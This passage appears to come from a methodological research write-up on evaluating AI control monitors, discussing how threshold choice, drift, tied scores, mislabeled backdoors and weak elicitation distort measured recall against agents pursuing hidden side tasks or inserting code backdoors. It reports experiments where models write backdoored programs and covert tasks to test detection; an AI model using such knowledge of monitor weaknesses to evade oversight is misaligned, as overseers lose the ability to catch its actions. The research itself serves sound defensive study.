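Having fewer honest runs from a newer agent could produce a false decline in monitor performance. If researchers had 372 honest runs from an old agent but only 59 from a new one that costs more to run, recall would fall from 56% to 45% even if the monitor separated honest and dishonest runs equally well for both agents. Reporting the actual false-positive rates would reveal the cause.

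One of the paper's tests, on an agent that works in a web browser, had only 23 independent honest cases. That was too few to measure a detection rate even at a 10% false-positive limit, so the paper doesn't report one. Plotting the missing rate as zero would have looked like a collapse in performance, even though the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

Even a certifiable threshold can give very unstable results. A further analysis of the paper's AgentDojo test was repeated ten times, each time using only one of the ten attempts per case. At the 10% limit, recall for the monitor that read only the visible transcript ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt the analysis used.

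### When a threshold drifts

Certification also assumes that new honest cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The thresholds that exceeded their 10% false-alarm limit in the main AgentDojo test suggest that this assumption can fail. One monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 honest cases (18.7%) and two others on 15 (20%). The first monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 earlier honest cases, so about four false alarms would have been typical. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that 14 or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if the old and new cases came from the same distribution. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the monitor gave higher suspicion scores to honest work on the new tasks.

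A change in the mix of tasks could have the same effect. At the 5% limit, both false alarms from the monitor that read only the transcript came from Slack tasks, where its false-positive rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

Drift can hide a decline as well as create one. Suppose a monitor has a separation of 3 standard deviations, and a new agent's honest runs score half a standard deviation higher than the old agent's, while its misbehaving runs score the same. If researchers keep the old 5% threshold, recall stays at 91% and the false-positive rate rises to 12.6%. If they reset the threshold, the false-positive rate returns to 5% and recall falls to 80%. Setting a separate threshold for every pairing, as METR does, avoids the hidden rise in false positives but adds sampling error to each threshold.

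Researchers can measure sampling error separately from drift. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026), a study of detectors that make one decision per recorded clip, leaves each detector unchanged, redraws the people in its calibration data 1,000 times and resets the 10% threshold each time. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which people were in the calibration sample, but not how they would change with a different kind of person or, in this case, a different kind of task.

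### Scores with too few values

A monitor that gives only whole-number scores offers few thresholds to choose from. Pramod and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 and a 10% limit on false alarms. The next table compares three monitors that looked for harmful jobs split into smaller requests.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall within the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.941 | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.945 | 55% |
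| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.968 | 97% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a slightly higher AUROC than a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its recall is 33 points lower. Haiku gave each run a single whole-number score. A threshold of 9 would have flagged 13.7% of harmless runs, which is over the false-positive limit, and the next threshold, 10, flagged none. Haiku's recall was therefore measured at a false-positive rate of zero. The Qwen scores are averages of five answers, which gives many more possible thresholds. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single whole numbers, but one of its thresholds happened to suit the limit.

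Choosing randomly among tied runs to fill the 10% limit would flag every run that scored 10 and 73% of those that scored 9. If 95% of harmful runs scored 9 or more, recall would rise from 55% to about 84%. Joining the points on an ROC curve with straight lines also assumes that ties are broken at random, and *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* notes that there may be no fixed threshold that reaches the points in between.

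Stricter limits make ties more of a problem. When Pramod and colleagues tried a limit of 2%, five of six combinations of monitoring method and type of misuse had no usable threshold for the Gemma 4 model. Ties can also make confidence intervals very wide. One Gemma monitor had a recall of 78% at the 10% limit, but 12% of its bootstrap samples had no usable threshold. The researchers counted those samples as zero recall, so the 95% interval extends down to zero.

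A sudden loss of distinct scores can also indicate a software fault. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 reached its output limit while reasoning, before it gave a score, so the researchers' software recorded the lowest score. AUROC was 0.500, and it rose to 0.967 when they turned reasoning off. The fault had also reduced the number of distinct scores from 303 to 10, a drop that researchers can detect without knowing which runs are harmful.

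### Counting failed attempts as misbehaviour

Recall can also fall because some of the runs labelled as misbehaving contain nothing harmful. Suppose a share w of those runs are genuine. If the monitor has a recall of R on genuine runs and flags a share f of the others, then

$$\text{measured recall} = wR + (1-w)f$$

If w is lower for stronger models, detection will appear to decline even when R stays the same.

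In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) used a public set of programming problems for which people wrote the honest programs and eight models released by early 2025 wrote most of the backdoored ones. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote new honest and backdoored programs for the same problems, and a separate instance of Sonnet 5 scored each program from 0 to 100. The monitor was therefore newer and presumably more capable than the eight older models, and exactly as capable as the model that wrote the new programs.

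At a 2% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 85% of the older models' backdoors but only 6% of Sonnet 5's. But only 14 of Sonnet 5's 623 attempts had produced a working backdoor. On 54 problems where both the older models' backdoor and Sonnet 5's passed further checks, the monitor caught 74% and 72%, respectively.

These two comparisons use different problems, so the further checks do not explain the whole change. The 95% interval for the 2-point difference runs from −11 to 21 points, which is consistent with a substantial decline. The next table gives more complete results, with ties flagged at random to hold the false-positive rate at 2%.

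| Backdoors included | Honest programs that set the threshold | Older models caught | Sonnet 5 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, 623 problems | Each pair's own | 85% | 6% |
| Apparently working, 99 problems | People's | 77% | 37% |
| Checked, 54 problems | People's | 78% | 61% |
| Checked, 54 problems | Sonnet 5's | 83% | 74% |
| Checked, 54 problems | Each pair's own | 78% | 74% |

For the 99 problems, Debsarkar and Nahata gave Sonnet 5 up to 13 tries to produce an apparently working backdoor. They then checked whether each backdoor gave a wrong answer to an input the problem allowed. This ruled out 40 of Sonnet 5's backdoors but only 14 of the older models'. If a monitor caught 80% of genuine backdoors from either source and flagged 5% of those that failed the check, its measured recall before the check would be 69% for the older models and 50% for Sonnet 5. Mislabeling failed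 backdoors as genuine could alone produce a decline of about 20 points. In the study, the difference in recall fell from 40 points to 17 after the checks, though dropping problems accounts for part of that.

Failed backdoors had the opposite effect in the game that Engels and colleagues ran, because they counted as wins for the monitor.

The size of the decline also depends on which honest programs set the threshold. With the checked backdoors, the difference in recall between the older models and Sonnet 5 is 17 points if people's programs set the threshold and 9 if Sonnet 5's do. An operator running Sonnet 5 would see honest programs by Sonnet 5, so 74% is the relevant recall for that operator. The dataset contains no honest programs by the older models, so an equivalent figure can't be calculated for them.

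Debsarkar and Nahata acknowledge that the 2% threshold depends on the top two of 99 human programs. If the monitor flags only programs that score above the threshold, and not those tied with it, recall on Sonnet 5's checked backdoors falls from 61% to 54%. When the monitor scored the same program twice, the two scores matched only 41% to 72% of the time, depending on the type of program, and the confidence intervals don't include this source of error.

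Some real decline is still plausible. AUROC for separating the checked backdoors from people's honest programs fell from 0.958 for the older models to 0.904 for Sonnet 5, and the interval for the difference narrowly excludes zero. In the bell-curve model, that fall would lower recall at a 2% false-positive rate by 23 points, which is broadly consistent with the measured drop of 17 points.

### When a decline looks too gentle

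A gentle curve may only mean that the monitored models performed below their full ability. METR did not optimise its agents for combining a main task with a hidden one, and even GPT-5 often behaved suspiciously. METR thinks better elicitation, the prompting or training that gets a model to show what it can do, could substantially improve the agents' results and change the trends.

Poor elicitation of agents makes the decline look shallower if stronger agents have more unused ability. Suppose a weak agent's runs have a separation of 3 regardless of elicitation, while a strong agent's have a separation of 2.5 in the test but would have 1 with good elicitation. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall falls from 91% to 80% in the test, but would fall to 26% with good elicitation. Poor elicitation of monitors can have the opposite effect. If weak monitors would gain most from better prompts, a test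 with basic prompts makes detection look more sensitive to the capability gap than it would be with better prompts.

Some of METR's side tasks are so small that the transcript may contain almost no evidence of them. If a fifth of side tasks left no evidence, even a perfect monitor could catch only 81% of runs at a 5% false-positive rate. Differences between strong monitors would then shrink, because all of them would be close to 81%.

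Easy test cases also hide differences between monitors. Pramod and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 the same monitoring instructions for two kinds of misuse: harmful tasks that users had split into parts, and instructions that attackers had planted in the agent's tools. Each table cell gives AUROC, then recall within the 10% limit.

| Monitor size, billions of parameters | Split-up harmful jobs | Planted instructions |
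|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.953 / 95% | 0.984 / 99.8% |
| 9 | 0.948 / 93% | 0.959 / 88% |
| 4 | 0.942 / 90% | 0.919 / 73% |
| 2 | 0.901 / 78% | 0.814 / 46% |

Shrinking the monitor from 27 billion to 4 billion parameters lowers recall by 5 points on split-up jobs and by 27 points on planted instructions. AUROC on split-up jobs falls even less, by 0.011. A researcher who tested only split-up jobs might conclude that monitor size hardly matters above 4 billion parameters.

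Monitors may also score well by detecting something other than misbehaviour. Debsarkar and Nahata trained a simple classifier on how often words and pairs of words appear in a program. On the standard test set, it had an AUROC of 0.806 and beat 20 of 24 published monitors, whose median was 0.610. Another classifier, which used only three facts about each problem and nothing from the program, reached 0.766.

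The word classifier partly detects who wrote the code. Across the 99 problems, its AUROC was 0.749 when Sonnet 5 wrote both the honest and the backdoored programs, but 0.953 when people wrote the honest ones. A monitor that used the same clues could appear to improve against a newer model if that model's style differed more from the style of the human programs. Debsarkar and Nahata do not show that any published monitor does this.

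### Checking whether a decline is real

To check whether a steep decline is noise, a researcher can first bootstrap both agents' runs, keeping each task's runs together and resetting the threshold for every draw. The confidence interval should be for the difference between the two agents' recalls, which is the size of the decline. This comparison takes more honest runs than the minimum for certification. In the bell-curve model with a separation of 2, keeping the threshold's contribution to the standard error of recall below 5 percentage points takes about 250 independent honest runs per agent at a 5% false-positive rate and about 800 at 1%.

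Full ROC curves show whether the decline depends on the choice of threshold. For the checked backdoors, with people's honest programs, the difference between the older models and Sonnet 5 was 19 points at a 1% false-positive rate, 17 at 2% and 8 at 5%, and the interval at 5% included zero. A paper that reported only one of these figures could have suggested a steep decline or almost none, depending on which it chose. If two agents' curves coincide but their reported recalls differ, the monitor is operating at different points on the same curve.

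Researchers should check the misbehaving runs from both agents by the same rules and on the same problems. They should also collect honest runs from each agent, ideally with prompts that differ only in the request to misbehave. Debsarkar and Nahata found that their original prompts led Sonnet 5 to lay out honest and backdoored programs differently, which made it easier for the word classifier to separate them. The classifier had more difficulty when they requested the honest programs with a version of the backdoor prompt.

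Swapping one set of programs at a time can then show where the decline comes from. On the problems with apparently working backdoors, the Sonnet 5 monitor had an AUROC of 0.944 with human-written honest programs and the older models' backdoored programs. Replacing the honest programs with Sonnet 5's raised the AUROC to 0.966, a change within the noise from rescoring. Replacing the backdoored programs with Sonnet 5's, while keeping the human-written honest programs, lowered it to 0.755. The decline therefore came from the backdoored programs, which is also where the invalid labels were.
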